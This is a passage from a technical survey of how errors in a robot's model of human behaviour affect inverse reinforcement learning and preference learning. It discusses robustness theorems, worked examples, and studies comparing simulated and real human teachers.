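Hong and colleagues prove that a small error in the model of the person can produce a large error in the inferred objective. Their theorem covers tasks with continuous actions and robots that choose the weights under which the observed actions are most probable. For any human model, any set of demonstrations and any ε > 0, there is a possible person whose Kullback-Leibler divergence from the model stays below ε in every state and under every objective, but for whom the robot's squared error in the weights exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidate weight vectors. This holds even though each demonstrated action is the one this person was most likely to take.

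In an invented example, a driver picks a steering angle between 0 (far left) and 1 (far right), and the robot observes 0.7. Under the robot's model, that angle has a probability density of 0.5 for drivers who want to go left and 2 for drivers who want to go right, so the robot favours "right" by 4 to 1. But when this driver wants to go left, the true density rises to 10 within a band of width 0.0001 around 0.7. A robot with an accurate model of this driver would favour "left" by 5 to 1. The divergence between driver and model is only 0.002 because the band is so narrow, and narrowing it further reduces the divergence without changing either inference.

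The proof constructs the same kind of person, whose habit covers exactly the demonstrated actions and appears only under the true objective. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, partly because the demonstrations may not represent what the person would usually do. In the example, the driver chooses an angle inside the band on only about one trip in 1,000. It is their most likely angle only in the sense that no other band of that width is likelier, and the chance of all five demonstrations falling inside it is about one in 10¹⁵. The theorem shows that no guarantee can cover every person and every set of demonstrations, but it doesn't show that typical demonstrations are dangerous.

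### A bound on the average error

For typical demonstrations, Hong and colleagues give an upper limit:

E‖θ̂ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[D(θ\*)].

Here D(θ\*) is the divergence between the person's choices and the model's predictions when both use the true weights, averaged over the states the person visits. The left side averages over sets of demonstrations. If a better model halves the divergence, the limit on the squared error halves too.

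The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. For every state and action, the logarithm of the action's probability, plotted against the weights, must curve downwards at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. This means c measures how quickly the fit worsens as the weights move away from their best-fitting values. The larger c is, the less a slightly wrong model can move the estimate. If very different weights predict almost the same behaviour, c is close to zero and the limit allows almost any error.

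With plenty of data, the bound follows from a short argument. The robot prefers θ̂ to θ\* because θ̂ fits the behaviour better, by D(θ\*) − D(θ̂). A divergence is never negative, so this advantage is at most D(θ\*). But the curvature means that weights at a given distance from the best fit must fit worse by at least c/2 times the squared distance. Therefore (c/2)‖θ̂ − θ\*‖² ≤ D(θ\*), which rearranges to the bound. (The published proof takes a longer route. At one step it treats an average over the person's actual choices as a divergence at the inferred weights, which in general it isn't. The short argument doesn't need that step.)

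The bound covers only the error that a wrong model adds. Hong and colleagues assume that the correct model would recover the true weights exactly and that no other weights would fit equally well, so they exclude errors from having too few demonstrations.

The repeated choice between a zone and a detour shows how tight the limit is. As before, the detour costs 1, the true zone penalty is 3 and the driver has β = 1. Suppose the robot considers penalties from 0 to 5. If p is the chance of taking the detour, the curvature is β²p(1 − p), and c is its smallest value over that range, for the driver or for the robot's model:

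| Assumed β̃ | Inferred penalty | Squared error | Divergence | 2/c | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 0.067 | 113 | 7.6 |
| 0.8 | 3.5 | 0.25 | 0.009 | 113 | 1.1 |
| 1 (correct) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 113 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.130 | 1,491 | 193 |

The limit is informative for β̃ = 0.8, but for β̃ = 2 it rules nothing out, because no two candidates have a squared distance above 25. A robot that assumes the driver is reliable predicts the detour almost with certainty whether the penalty is 4 or 5, so c becomes very small. The guarantee is therefore weakest for robots that overestimate expertise.

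### When the condition fails

Hong and colleagues describe a small case that breaks the condition. On a three-by-three grid, the value of moving up from the centre is the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Moving up is the best action only if θ is below 4 or above 6, as it would be if the alternative were always worth 6. With β = 1, a person would choose "up" over such an alternative 95% of the time if θ is 1 or 9, but 27% of the time if θ is 5. The fit then has two peaks, and a model error too small to notice can change which one is higher and move the estimate from 1 to 9.

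Taken literally, the condition also fails in ordinary tasks, because it has to hold in every state. In a corridor where the predicted move is the same under every objective, no positive c exists. A state with four moves has only three independent probabilities, too few to determine the warehouse task's five weights, or even the four that are free when the weights must add up to 1. The short argument above only needs the curvature to be positive on average over the states the person visits, so moves in one part of the warehouse can provide information about the weights that moves in another part don't. Hong and colleagues also suspect that a weaker assumption would be enough.

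They go on to limit the divergence itself for two biases. If a person misjudges the transition probabilities by at most Δ in total for any action, the divergence is at most 2|A|R_max Δ/(1 − γ)², where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. If the person discounts by γ\* and the robot assumes γ̃, it is at most

2|A|R_max |γ̃ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*)).

Both limits shrink to zero as the bias does, but they are very loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the second limit is 167. Even a robot that believed people moved completely at random would have a divergence of at most log 5, or about 1.6.

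### Gridworlds, a lunar lander and ten people

Hong and colleagues tested whether the error is smaller in practice than these limits allow. Three of their environments were eight-by-four grids with lava, a distant goal and a nearer waypoint that gave a reward of 1. The robot had to infer only the goal's reward, which was 3, and it considered 64 values from 1 to 4. Moves went astray 30% of the time. One group of simulated people underestimated this risk and headed for the goal even where stopping at the waypoint was the better choice. Another group was short-sighted and settled for the waypoint too readily. The researchers calculated how often each person would visit each state, so no sampling error affected the results.

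In all three grids, the error in the inferred reward grew with the divergence in behavior, but less than proportionally. As people's beliefs about the risk became less accurate, both the error and the divergence rose much faster in one grid than in the other two. How differently a person acts therefore predicted the error better than how wrong their beliefs were.

In the lunar lander tests, actions were continuous, and the robot had to infer the horizontal position of the landing pad from 32 possible values. Some simulated pilots misjudged how much the lander accelerates per unit of power. Others were still learning, which the researchers simulated by stopping training early. Each data set contained 10,000 observations. The error in the inferred position again rose less than proportionally with the error in the model of the pilot.

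For the test with human data, ten people played a version with discrete controls. They tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. Hong and colleagues trained a single policy to imitate the pooled recordings and used it as the true human. The robot's model of the human started as a near-optimal pilot and took a growing share of its actions from this policy. As the model got closer to the policy, the error in the inferred pad position shrank, with no sign that a small error in the model caused a large error in the position. The same held when the robot kept the near-optimal model and the simulated human moved from near-optimal to human-like behaviour.

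The human test is weaker than it sounds because the pooled policy is one artificial pilot with the average habits of ten people, so differences between them couldn't mislead the robot. The robot's model also improved by mixing in the right answer, whereas a psychologist improving a model might fix one habit and get another wrong. Every experiment had a single unknown number, and it is much easier to guarantee one best-fitting value for a single number than for five weights at once.

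### Which mistakes are harmless?

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) ask which mistakes in the robot's model of the person do no harm. They assume unlimited data, so the robot knows the person's policy exactly and picks a reward that reproduces it under its model. The model is robust to a different kind of person than it assumes if it can reproduce whatever such a person does and every reward the robot could infer from that person is equivalent to the true one. The inferred rewards must also be equivalent to the true one when the model is correct.

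"Equivalent" has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, the two rewards have the same optimal policies. In the strong one, they rank all policies in the same order. The standard models tolerate these mistakes:

| The robot assumes that people are | Mistakes that preserve the optimal policies | Mistakes that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Noisy-rational | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong β only |
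| Maximising reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour | No simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus only |

For example, suppose a driver takes the best route 70% of the time and otherwise picks any other route at random, however bad. A robot that assumes the driver is noisily rational will still find the best route. But it will infer that all the other routes are equally bad, so it will choose badly if the best one is closed. Assuming that the driver is optimal can't support the stronger guarantee even when the assumption is right, because an optimal driver never reveals how the worse routes compare.

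The theorem tolerates a wrong β because it lets the robot rescale the entire reward. This fits the earlier result that a wrong β distorts the inferred preferences only when something fixes the size of the weights. If the robot can't rescale the reward, the guarantee can fail. With three detours of different costs, no zone penalty reproduced the driver's choices under a wrong β̃, so the model did not meet the condition that it can reproduce the person's behaviour. The guarantee also covers only the environment where the person acted. Skalse and Abate show that no standard model can guarantee the right policy once the transition probabilities or the discount factor change, even if the human model is correct.

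### A discount factor that is slightly wrong

None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even by the weaker standard. In 2023 Skalse and Abate presumed that a slight error in either would still produce a similar ranking of policies, but their 2024 paper disproved this. In it, they replace equivalence with the STARC distance, which is 0 for two rewards that rank policies the same way and 1 for two that rank them in opposite order. They call a model ε-robust to a certain kind of person if the inferred reward is never more than ε from the true one.

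Researchers have proved that, for the noisy-rational model, the error in the objective stays small exactly when the person acts as the model predicts for some reward within ε of their own, so a bias is harmless only if a slightly different preference could explain the same behavior.

A wrong discount factor fails this test. Suppose that actions make some difference to what happens next, and that potential shaping doesn't change the behavior that a human model predicts. If the robot's discount factor then differs at all from the person's, the model isn't ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. An objective that ranks all policies equally is 0.5 away from any that doesn't, so in the worst case the robot can do no better than if it assumed that the person doesn't care about anything.

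An example with three states shows why. A driver can go straight to the destination or stop at a depot on the way. We can take any objective for this driver, add 990 points for driving to the depot and subtract 1,000 for driving on from there. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later loss counts as 990 points, so the changes cancel out and the driver's behaviour stays the same. With a discount factor of 0.98, the loss counts as only 980 points, so the stop becomes 10 points more attractive. A robot that assumes 0.99 can't tell the original objective from the changed one, though they may call for different routes for someone who discounts at 0.98. Bringing the discount factors closer together doesn't solve the problem, because larger point changes can have the same effect. If we add 9,900 points and subtract 10,000, the changes still cancel out at 0.99, but the stop becomes 10 points more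 attractive at 0.989.

Judging the result by the robot's own discount factor doesn't avoid the problem either. Some pairs of objectives lead a person with γ = 0.98 to act identically but rank policies differently at γ = 0.99. The robot infers the same objective in both cases. If the two are nearly opposite, the inferred objective must be at least about 0.5 away from one of them.

The theorem on wrong transition probabilities has the same form and applies to any error in them, however small. Suppose the robot thinks moves always succeed, while the person plans for a 1% chance of slipping. One objective gives 1 point for a move to the right, whether or not it slips. Another takes away 1 point if the move succeeds and gives 199 if it slips. With the person's odds, both average 1 point per move, so the person acts the same way under either. But under the robot's assumption that nothing slips,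 the first rewards moving right and the second penalizes it equally. Skalse and Abate give a similar example on a floor where moves go straight ahead only a third of the time.

A third theorem covers any small change in behaviour, whatever causes it. A driver with β = 1 who prefers the road by 0.01 points takes it 50.25% of the time. A driver who prefers the direct route by the same margin takes the road 49.75% of the time. The two behave almost identically but rank the routes in opposite order. Skalse and Abate prove that if behaviour may deviate even slightly from the human model, no model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward can guarantee a distance below 1.

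Requiring all rewards to have the same size doesn't solve this if every reward function of that size remains a candidate. Potential shaping can then account for nearly all of a reward's size, leaving the part that affects behaviour as small as before. A weighted sum of a few features usually can't include arbitrary potential shaping, so this theorem doesn't directly apply to a robot whose reward takes that form.

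### Why the two sets of results differ

The theorems are compatible because they answer different questions. Hong and colleagues limit the average error for a given true objective. Under Skalse and Abate's definition, a single pair of objectives that the robot might confuse rules out robustness, even if the robot would get nearly all others right. In the examples above, the smaller the robot's mistake, the more extreme those pairs have to be, with bonuses of thousands of points that almost cancel or a large prize for slipping. Skalse and Abate note that their definition also works for a restricted set of likely objectives. If the true objective lies in that set with 95% probability, and the robot looks for its answer there, any guarantee that holds on the set holds with at least 95% probability.

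The size of the error also depends on how distance is measured. The two drivers with weak preferences differ by only 0.02 points, so their squared distance is 0.0004, but their STARC distance is 1. STARC is the better guide to what a robot will do, but reversing two weak preferences counts as the worst possible error under it, even though the person would lose little.

Identifiability explains most of the remaining disagreement. Hong and colleagues assume that only one set of weights fits best, which excludes the confusable pairs that Skalse and Abate's theorems rely on. In the grid experiments, the robot was given the waypoint's value and everything else except the goal's reward, so it couldn't infer a bonus that would cancel out later. A slightly wrong discount factor could therefore shift its estimate only a little. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems have more than one best-fitting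 reward, and that nobody has established how often strong log-concavity holds. They also concede that restricting the set of possible rewards can remove their negative results. For instance, if only one step in the task carries a reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal.

The more optimistic result seems closer to the truth for a robot that learns a few weights on features a person would recognise, as in the warehouse, provided the demonstrations are varied enough to separate the weights. Skalse and Abate's warnings are more relevant to a neural network that can assign any reward to any step, since little prevents it from finding one of the extreme rewards. A designer cannot calculate the error in advance in either case, because the upper limit of Hong and colleagues depends on how the person really behaves under their true objective, and a designer who knew that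 would not need the limit.

### When the robot has to learn the human model too

Without further assumptions, a robot cannot correct a slightly wrong model of a person by learning that model from the same behaviour as the objective. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that any objective fits any behaviour under some way of planning. For example, a driver who always takes the road may prefer it and plan well. They may also prefer the direct route but always choose what they want least, or want nothing at all and follow a fixed rule to take the road.

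A preference for simple explanations does not rule out the strange ones. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* summarises Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that a robot looking for the simplest combination of objective and human model will always find degenerate solutions of this kind. The fixed rule, for example, takes hardly more space to describe than the behaviour itself. The explanation we would consider right has to describe both what the driver wants and how they fall short of it, so it is rarely the shortest.

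Joint estimation of preferences and expertise avoids this result because it doesn't learn the human model freely. In the noisy-rational rule, the only unknown about how people plan is a single number β, which can't be negative. This restriction matters because only βQ affects behaviour, so a person with β = −1 and the opposite objective would make exactly the same choices as a person with β = 1. Requiring β to be positive makes better actions always more likely, which excludes the perfectly bad planner. The noisy-rational rule also excludes a planner who follows a fixed rule whatever the objective, because a person whose objective has no influence has β = 0 and acts at random. The robot still faces a trade-off between β and the size of the weights, which it can settle by fixing that size.

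The assumption that people tend towards what they want doesn't come from the data, so more data can't confirm it. It also doesn't protect the robot from systematic biases, which a single number can't describe.

### Limits on loss instead of a human model

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replace the human model with a weaker assumption. For each demonstrator, the designer sets an upper limit ε on how much reward that person loses compared with the best possible behaviour. The robot then keeps every reward function under which nobody exceeds their limit. The method requires no assumption about why people fall short, so it allows for noise, short-sightedness and false beliefs. To give the limits a fixed scale, the rewards of all state-action pairs must be non-negative and add up to 1.

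A simplified example uses the two routes from the section on scoring. Route A takes 4 units of time and crosses zones twice, route B takes 6 and crosses none, and the true weights are 0.6 on time and 0.4 on crossings. One person takes route B, which costs 0.4 more than A. On a second map, where A has four crossings, another person takes A, which costs 0.4 more than B. If the robot knows that neither person's choice costs over 0.4 more than the better route, the first choice implies that the weight on time is at most 0.6, and the second that it is at least 0.6, so the robot can infer the true weights exactly from two wrong choices.

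The example also shows how much depends on the declared limits:

| Declared limit for both people | Weights on time that remain possible |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | None |
| 0.4 (their actual loss) | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.57 to 0.65 |

Kim and colleagues' guarantees all assume that the limits are high enough to keep the acceptable rewards in the set. Under this assumption, a new demonstrator can only shrink the set or leave it unchanged. The set is sure to shrink if the newcomer's limit is smaller than the share of time they spend on new state-action pairs, divided by the number of pairs that earlier demonstrators visited. For example, if earlier demonstrators visited 100 pairs and the newcomer spends 20% of the time on new ones, a limit below 0.002 is enough.

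Two further theorems concern how far the truly optimal policy could fall short under the rewards that remain. One bounds this shortfall by the difference between optimal behaviour and that of some mixture of the demonstrators, plus the mixture's average declared limit. This bound is useful only if the demonstrators are good, at least collectively.

The other theorem applies even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal. It requires that every wrong reward, meaning one under which the optimal policy falls short by more than δ, has a demonstrator who meets two conditions. Their actual loss under some acceptable reward must be within δ of their declared limit, and switching from that reward to the wrong one must increase the optimal policy's advantage over them. Their loss under the wrong reward then exceeds the limit, so the robot discards that reward. The optimal policy falls short by at most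 δ under every reward that remains. In the two-route example, each person rules out the errors on one side.

This guarantee doesn't ensure that the inferred reward is useful. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, including the right one, so its shortfall is zero, which satisfies every limit. Yet it gives a robot no basis for choosing what to do. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and rule out constant rewards by selecting the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline policy known to be much worse. The theorems still don't guarantee that a policy optimal under the selected reward will be good under the true one.

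They tested the method on 20-by-20 grids with 20 portals that served as short cuts. Each simulated person knew only some of the portals and otherwise took the best route without them. The score was the shortfall of the optimal policy under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 maps. The comparison method was maximum-entropy inference with β = 1 for everybody:

| Demonstrators | Method | Shortfall with 1 person | Shortfall with 20 people |
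|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Limits on loss | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Limits on loss | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the second case nobody came close to optimal behaviour, but together they covered all the portals, as the coverage theorem requires. Maximum entropy hardly improved because it favours whatever most people do, and 19 out of 20 people walked past any given portal. The comparison doesn't include a method that estimates each person's expertise. The score also has the weakness just described, since a constant reward would get a perfect 0.

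A second test was less vulnerable to this. Kim and colleagues trained a small language model to judge solutions to arithmetic tasks, using five simulated demonstrators who could each operate only one of five tools. They checked how often the model preferred the correct solution to one with at most one error. A reward that rated every solution the same would score 50%. Their method scored 64% with one demonstrator and 75% with all five, while maximum entropy averaged 32%.

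The limits are hard to obtain, because a person's loss depends on the objective that the robot is trying to infer. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and lowering them gradually, while watching how well the learned reward performs and how often demonstrators exceed their limits. If no reward satisfies all the limits, as in the first row of the two-route example, the designer knows that one of them is too low. But a limit can be too low even when some rewards satisfy all the limits, and the robot then discards the true objective without warning.

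## Do results from simulated people carry over to real ones?

A simulated human is a model of a person, so the experimenter who writes one has to make assumptions about how people behave, just as the robot does. In the main warehouse tests, the simulated drivers followed the noisy-rational rule, and the joint robot assumed the same rule. A test like this shows a method at its best because the method's assumption about people is exactly right. Real drivers won't follow the rule exactly, and we can't tell from the test how much larger the robot's error would be with them.

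Some conclusions don't depend on how lifelike the simulated person is. In the example of the zone and the detour, a robot that overestimates β infers too small a zone penalty, whether the driver is a program or a person. But we can't learn from simulation what β real drivers have, or whether a single β describes them. The direction of an error is therefore more likely to carry over to real people than its size or the ranking of methods.

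### Simulated teachers with different faults

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, made an early attempt to test methods on several kinds of simulated people. They studied preference-based reinforcement learning, in which a teacher compares two short clips of a robot's behaviour and a neural network learns a reward function from many such choices. Earlier work had simulated a perfect teacher who always picks the clip with the higher total reward. The new teacher is a program with four steps:

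1. If the total reward of both clips is below a threshold, it skips the question.
2. If the totals are nearly equal, it calls the clips equally good.
3. Otherwise it picks one by the noisy-rational rule. It can also have a short memory, which gives the end of a clip more weight than the beginning.
4. With probability ε, it reports the opposite of what it picked.

Lee and colleagues gave each simulated teacher only one fault, to isolate its effect. The noisy teacher has β = 1, and the mistaken teacher reverses 10% of its answers. The forgetful teacher gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next, so the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry 65% of the weight.

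Two leading methods, tested on two simulated walking robots and two robot-arm tasks, did fairly well when the teacher's answers were correct but often did poorly with a noisy teacher or one who made mistakes. On a four-legged robot, teachers who skipped questions or declared ties were more useful than one who always answered correctly.

Both methods interpret every choice by the noisy-rational rule with β = 1. Under that rule, a teacher picks the worse clip 27% of the time if the clips differ by 1 point, and 0.7% of the time if they differ by 5. The mistaken teacher picks the worse clip 10% of the time in either case. A robot that fits the rule to each comparison separately would infer a difference of 2.2 points both times, so it couldn't tell a strong preference from a weak one. However, the noisy teacher follows the rule that the methods assume, so a wrong assumption can't be the only reason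 for the poor results, and noisy answers also carry less information.

The settings are round numbers, and Lee and colleagues concede that real people may not fit any single fault exactly. The meaning of β = 1 also depends on the size of the rewards, so the same setting can describe an almost random teacher in one task and an almost perfect one in another.

Researchers still use these faults in simulations. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts them to teachers who approve or reject a single clip. But researchers have often used simulated teachers as a substitute for tests with real people, rather than as preparation for them. According to *PrefCLM* (2024), most work in the field relies on scripted teachers that compute their preferences from an engineered reward function. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026)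 cite a review covering 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms on anyone but themselves.

### When people step in, and how well they correct

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded real people before building a simulated one. Eight people with remote-control experience supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks, which gave 24 runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. The participants could take over at any time with a hand controller. To judge what they did, the researchers trained a near-optimal controller for each task and used its value function V\*, which estimates how close each situation is to success.

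A common type of simulated supervisor steps in when the robot's current action is much worse than the best one available. The real people did not behave like this. Compared with the best action, the robot's action was about as good when they took over as when they didn't. The difference was in the progress over the last k steps,

V\*(sₜ) − V\*(sₜ₋ₖ),

which was lower before takeovers than at other times for all eight participants. They tended to wait until the robot had stalled or was losing ground.

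This delay matters to a robot that infers preferences from corrections. Suppose a robot arm starts to go wrong at step 10 and the person takes over at step 20. A robot that assumes people react at once will treat steps 10 to 19 as approved and look for the fault in step 20. Wang and Fitzgerald's analysis also suggests that the timing of corrections reflects what the robot did earlier.

The instructions to participants may have contributed to this result. According to the paper, participants took over when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the researchers asked them to do this, it is less surprising that stalled progress predicts takeovers.

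Many methods also assume that corrections are close to optimal. Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated that the task would take, on average, 1.91 times as long after an action from a person's demonstration as after the best action, and 3.16 times as long after a correction. In 83% of the interventions, the robot advanced more slowly than it would have under the near-optimal controller, and in 30.1% it ended up further from success than before. Still, the person's action was better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant.

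The figure of 3.16 is hard to take literally because it describes single actions, and one small movement rarely triples the remaining time unless the robot drops something or has almost finished. Part of the figure may come from errors in the learned value function for movements that the near-optimal controller rarely made. The measure also counts only time, so a person who moves slowly to avoid knocking something over looks unskilled. Participants could only shift the gripper and open or close it, so some of their detours may have been the best they could do, as with the joystick users in Jonnavittula and Losey's study.

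People also tended to correct the robot towards a different solution from the one it eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the other side. A robot that treats every correction as the ideal action would then have to learn two incompatible ways of doing the task.

The researchers used these findings to build a new simulated supervisor. It steps in with one probability if recent progress is below a threshold and with another if it isn't, and a half-trained controller supplies its corrections. They compared its timing with that of real people on recordings they had held back:

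| Simulated supervisor | Share of its interventions that match a real one | Share of real interventions it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in at random, as often as people do | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Reacts to a bad action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Reacts to stalled progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |

The new model is clearly the best of the three, but more than 80% of its interventions come when the real person did nothing.

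A simulated person can still be useful if it leads researchers to the right conclusions. In one test of this, four people supervised six learning methods on two tasks, for a total of 48 runs. Ranking the methods by final success gave exactly the same order with the progress-based simulated supervisor as with the real people, but different orders with the other two simulated supervisors. For example, the one that reacts to bad actions favoured a method that imitates corrections.

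The chance of matching the order of six methods by luck is 1 in 720. But the order comes from only four people, and the researchers had tuned the supervisor on recordings from similar tasks. The order also ranks methods by how well the robot learned a task, so the same supervisor might not correctly rank methods by how accurately they infer an objective.

### Are more lifelike simulated people more useful?

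In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulić and colleagues (2026) examined simulated people in another role, as partners for a robot to practise with. Two of the team, Kulić and Carreno-Medrano, also worked on the warehouse tests. The team built eight models of motorway drivers and fitted most of them to recordings of German traffic. They also built six models of a person handing over an object, using recordings of pairs of people. Some models follow simple rules, others are neural networks, and two of the driver models accelerate at random.

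The researchers trained robot policies with each model, then tested them with all the models in the same task, after fitting these again to separate recordings. They also scored how closely each model's behaviour resembled the human data, using several standard measures. If a designer picks the model that a given measure rates as most human, the cost of that choice is

(R_best − R_chosen) / (R_best − R_worst),

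where R is the average test reward of the policy trained with a model. A cost of 0 means that the measure picked the best training partner, and 1 means that it picked the worst:

| Measure of resemblance | Driving | Handover |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference in hand-picked features, such as speed | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Fréchet distance (compares the distributions of learned features) | 0.00 to 0.85 | 1.00 |
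| Density (how closely learned features cluster around human ones) | Mostly 0.44 or more | At most 0.02 |

The ranges come from different settings of the network that learned the features. No measure was reliable in both tasks and under all settings.

The first row includes two odd cases. The driving model whose speeds, accelerations and distances were closest to the human data crashed in 63% of simulations and left the road in 75%, yet the policies trained with it did best. In the handover task, the model closest to the human data reproduces variations of recorded movements without reacting to the robot, and the policies trained with it did worst.

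Jiang and colleagues suspect that bad drivers prepare a robot for difficult situations, as long as their behaviour has some structure. The random drivers crashed even more often, but the policies trained with them did poorly.

The average test reward may also have favoured policies trained with reckless drivers, because it gives equal weight to all eight driver models, and five of them crashed in more than 40% of simulations. To avoid this problem, we can look only at tests with one rule-based driver that almost never crashes. In those tests, policies trained with that same driver model earned an average reward of 26.9, and policies trained with any of five other models earned more.

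No real person drove near the robot or handed it anything, so the experiment can't show which model would best prepare it for people. It does show that a model can match human data on average and still be a poor choice for a particular purpose. This probably applies to inference too. Two simulated drivers could match a real driver's speed equally well even if one makes random mistakes and the other always drifts into the same zone. The robot would infer different preferences from them, and comparing speeds wouldn't reveal which one makes the same kind of mistakes as the real driver.

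### The same method with simulated and real teachers

A more direct check is to run one method with both kinds of teacher. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this for a method that learns from choices between clips. Across seven data sets, the average score was 78.6 with a scripted teacher and 75.5 with people. Two data sets for a simulated two-legged walker account for the whole drop:

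| Data sets | Scripted teacher | Human teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, mixed practice data | 66.3 | 59.4 |
| Walker, medium and expert data | 108.1 | 90.8 |
| Average of the other five | 75.2 | 75.6 |

So the small average difference hides a large one in a single task. (Two of the scripted scores are identical to the decimal, including their spread, so one of them may be a copying error.)

Kharyal and colleagues asked eight people to rate clips of simulated robots instead of comparing them. Their scripted teacher sorts clips into fixed bands by the reward built into the task. The people used between 4 and 12 bands, some of which held a single clip, and often gave different ratings to clips with similar rewards. Their method still worked almost as well with the human ratings as with scripted ones, and it beat an earlier rating-based method in both tasks (p < 0.006).

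These results are encouraging, but both comparisons measure the robot's final performance on the task, not how far the inferred objective is from what the teachers wanted. As the example of the two warehouse routes showed, a robot can choose the right route with the wrong weights and then fail on another map.

Two studies of language models compared simulated users with real ones. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026), the simulated participants exaggerated their edits, which made their preferences easier to infer than those of real people. A method tested only on simulated participants would therefore look better than it is. In *PRISM-X* (2026), simulated users ranked language models in 1,855 trials matched to those of 497 real people, and the models' overall scores from the two groups correlated at 0.98 to 0.99.

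Simulated users can produce such a high correlation without matching individual people. If half of all people prefer A and half prefer B, a simulation that assigns these preferences at random gets the average right but matches each person only half the time. *PRISM-X* therefore also compares the rankings trial by trial, using people's consistency with themselves as the baseline. A robot that learns from one driver needs this agreement at the individual level.

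### What can replace the ground truth?

Experimenters don't know a real person's true weights, so they usually assign participants an objective. Participants in Ghosal and colleagues' study saw the points for each tile colour, and players of the lunar landing game knew where to land. The experimenter can then compute errors and regret as in a simulation, but with mistakes made by real people.

Real people may not adopt the objective a study assigns them. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of a robot, with each clip's total reward shown on screen. They were supposed to use this number only when they couldn't decide. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the clip with the lower reward, because behaviour that scores well can still look clumsy.

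If a person's own weights differ from the ones an experimenter assigns, a comparison between methods can be reversed. Suppose the assigned weights are 1 on finishing the task and 0 on graceful movement, but the person's own weights are 0.8 and 0.2. A robot that infers the person's own weights perfectly has a squared error of 0.08 against the assigned ones. A robot with a worse human model that infers 0.9 and 0.1 has an error of only 0.02, so the experimenter would prefer the less accurate robot.

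Experimenters can also train participants to choose as the robot's model predicts. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tried this with two models of how people compare clips. In the first, people add up the rewards in each clip. In the second, they judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. Training people in the second model led to near-optimal robot behaviour more often than leaving them untrained, while training in the first gave comparatively poor results. Where it works, training reduces misspecification by changing the person instead of the robot, so the results are weaker evidence about people who haven't been trained.

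Researchers can avoid having to assign an objective by fitting the robot's model to some of a person's choices and checking how well it predicts the rest, as Teegavarapu and colleagues did for the timing of interventions. This works with people's own preferences, but it tests only prediction. A robot with the wrong β and the wrong zone penalty can still predict perfectly how often a driver takes one detour, so the choices held out for testing should come from different situations than the ones used for fitting.

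Observing varied choices can't reveal a bias that affects all of them. If a driver drifts on smooth floors and a robot mistakes this for indifference to the zone there, the robot may still predict the driver perfectly. Milli and Dragan also found that better prediction did not lead to better inference.

A third substitute is to ask people to judge what the robot does. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) used this approach to evaluate three reward models that score videos of robots. The data came from RoboArena, a project in which evaluators at several sites choose a task, run several robot policies without knowing which is which, and score each attempt from 0 to 100. For every pair of attempts with different scores, the paper checked whether the reward model ranked them in the same order as the evaluator, which guessing would do half the time.

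The models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs for pick-and-place tasks, but on only 52% to 62% when the robot had to use a tool. They tended to reward visible progress and overlook how the robot achieved it. In a separate example, a robot lifted a lid and knocked the lid into a bowl the robot had been told to avoid, and all three models still gave high rewards. A common older measure would miss this too, because it only checks whether predicted values rise over the course of an expert's video. Showing one of the models examples of failures, with a score for each moment, improved its agreement with people by about 10% on the hardest tasks.

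Rankings don't require people to perform the task. Someone who can't steer a robot arm can still see that the bowl has tipped over, so poor motor skill isn't mistaken for a preference. Evaluators can still be careless or favour a system they know. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) hides which policy made each video and asks for a written reason, which made the judgements more accurate.

Evaluators' errors also lower the measured agreement. If a reward model ranks a share a of pairs correctly and evaluators independently get a share e wrong, the two agree on

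a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

of the pairs. With e = 10%, a perfect reward model would score 90%, and one that is right on 70% of pairs would score 66%. To correct for this, the researcher has to know e, which is once more an assumption about how reliable people are.

A ranking also doesn't show how much worse one attempt is than another. Reversing two attempts that scored 70 and 71 counts as much as reversing two that scored 0 and 100, although the second error could do far more harm. It doesn't show which weight is wrong either, or whether the person who will live with the robot shares the evaluator's standards.

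For the warehouse, a researcher could combine demonstrations with rankings. The same person would first drive the robot, then watch and rank the routes it plans under different assumptions about their expertise, without knowing which assumption produced each route. The driving would supply real mistakes, and the ranking would provide a check that doesn't depend on how well the person steers.
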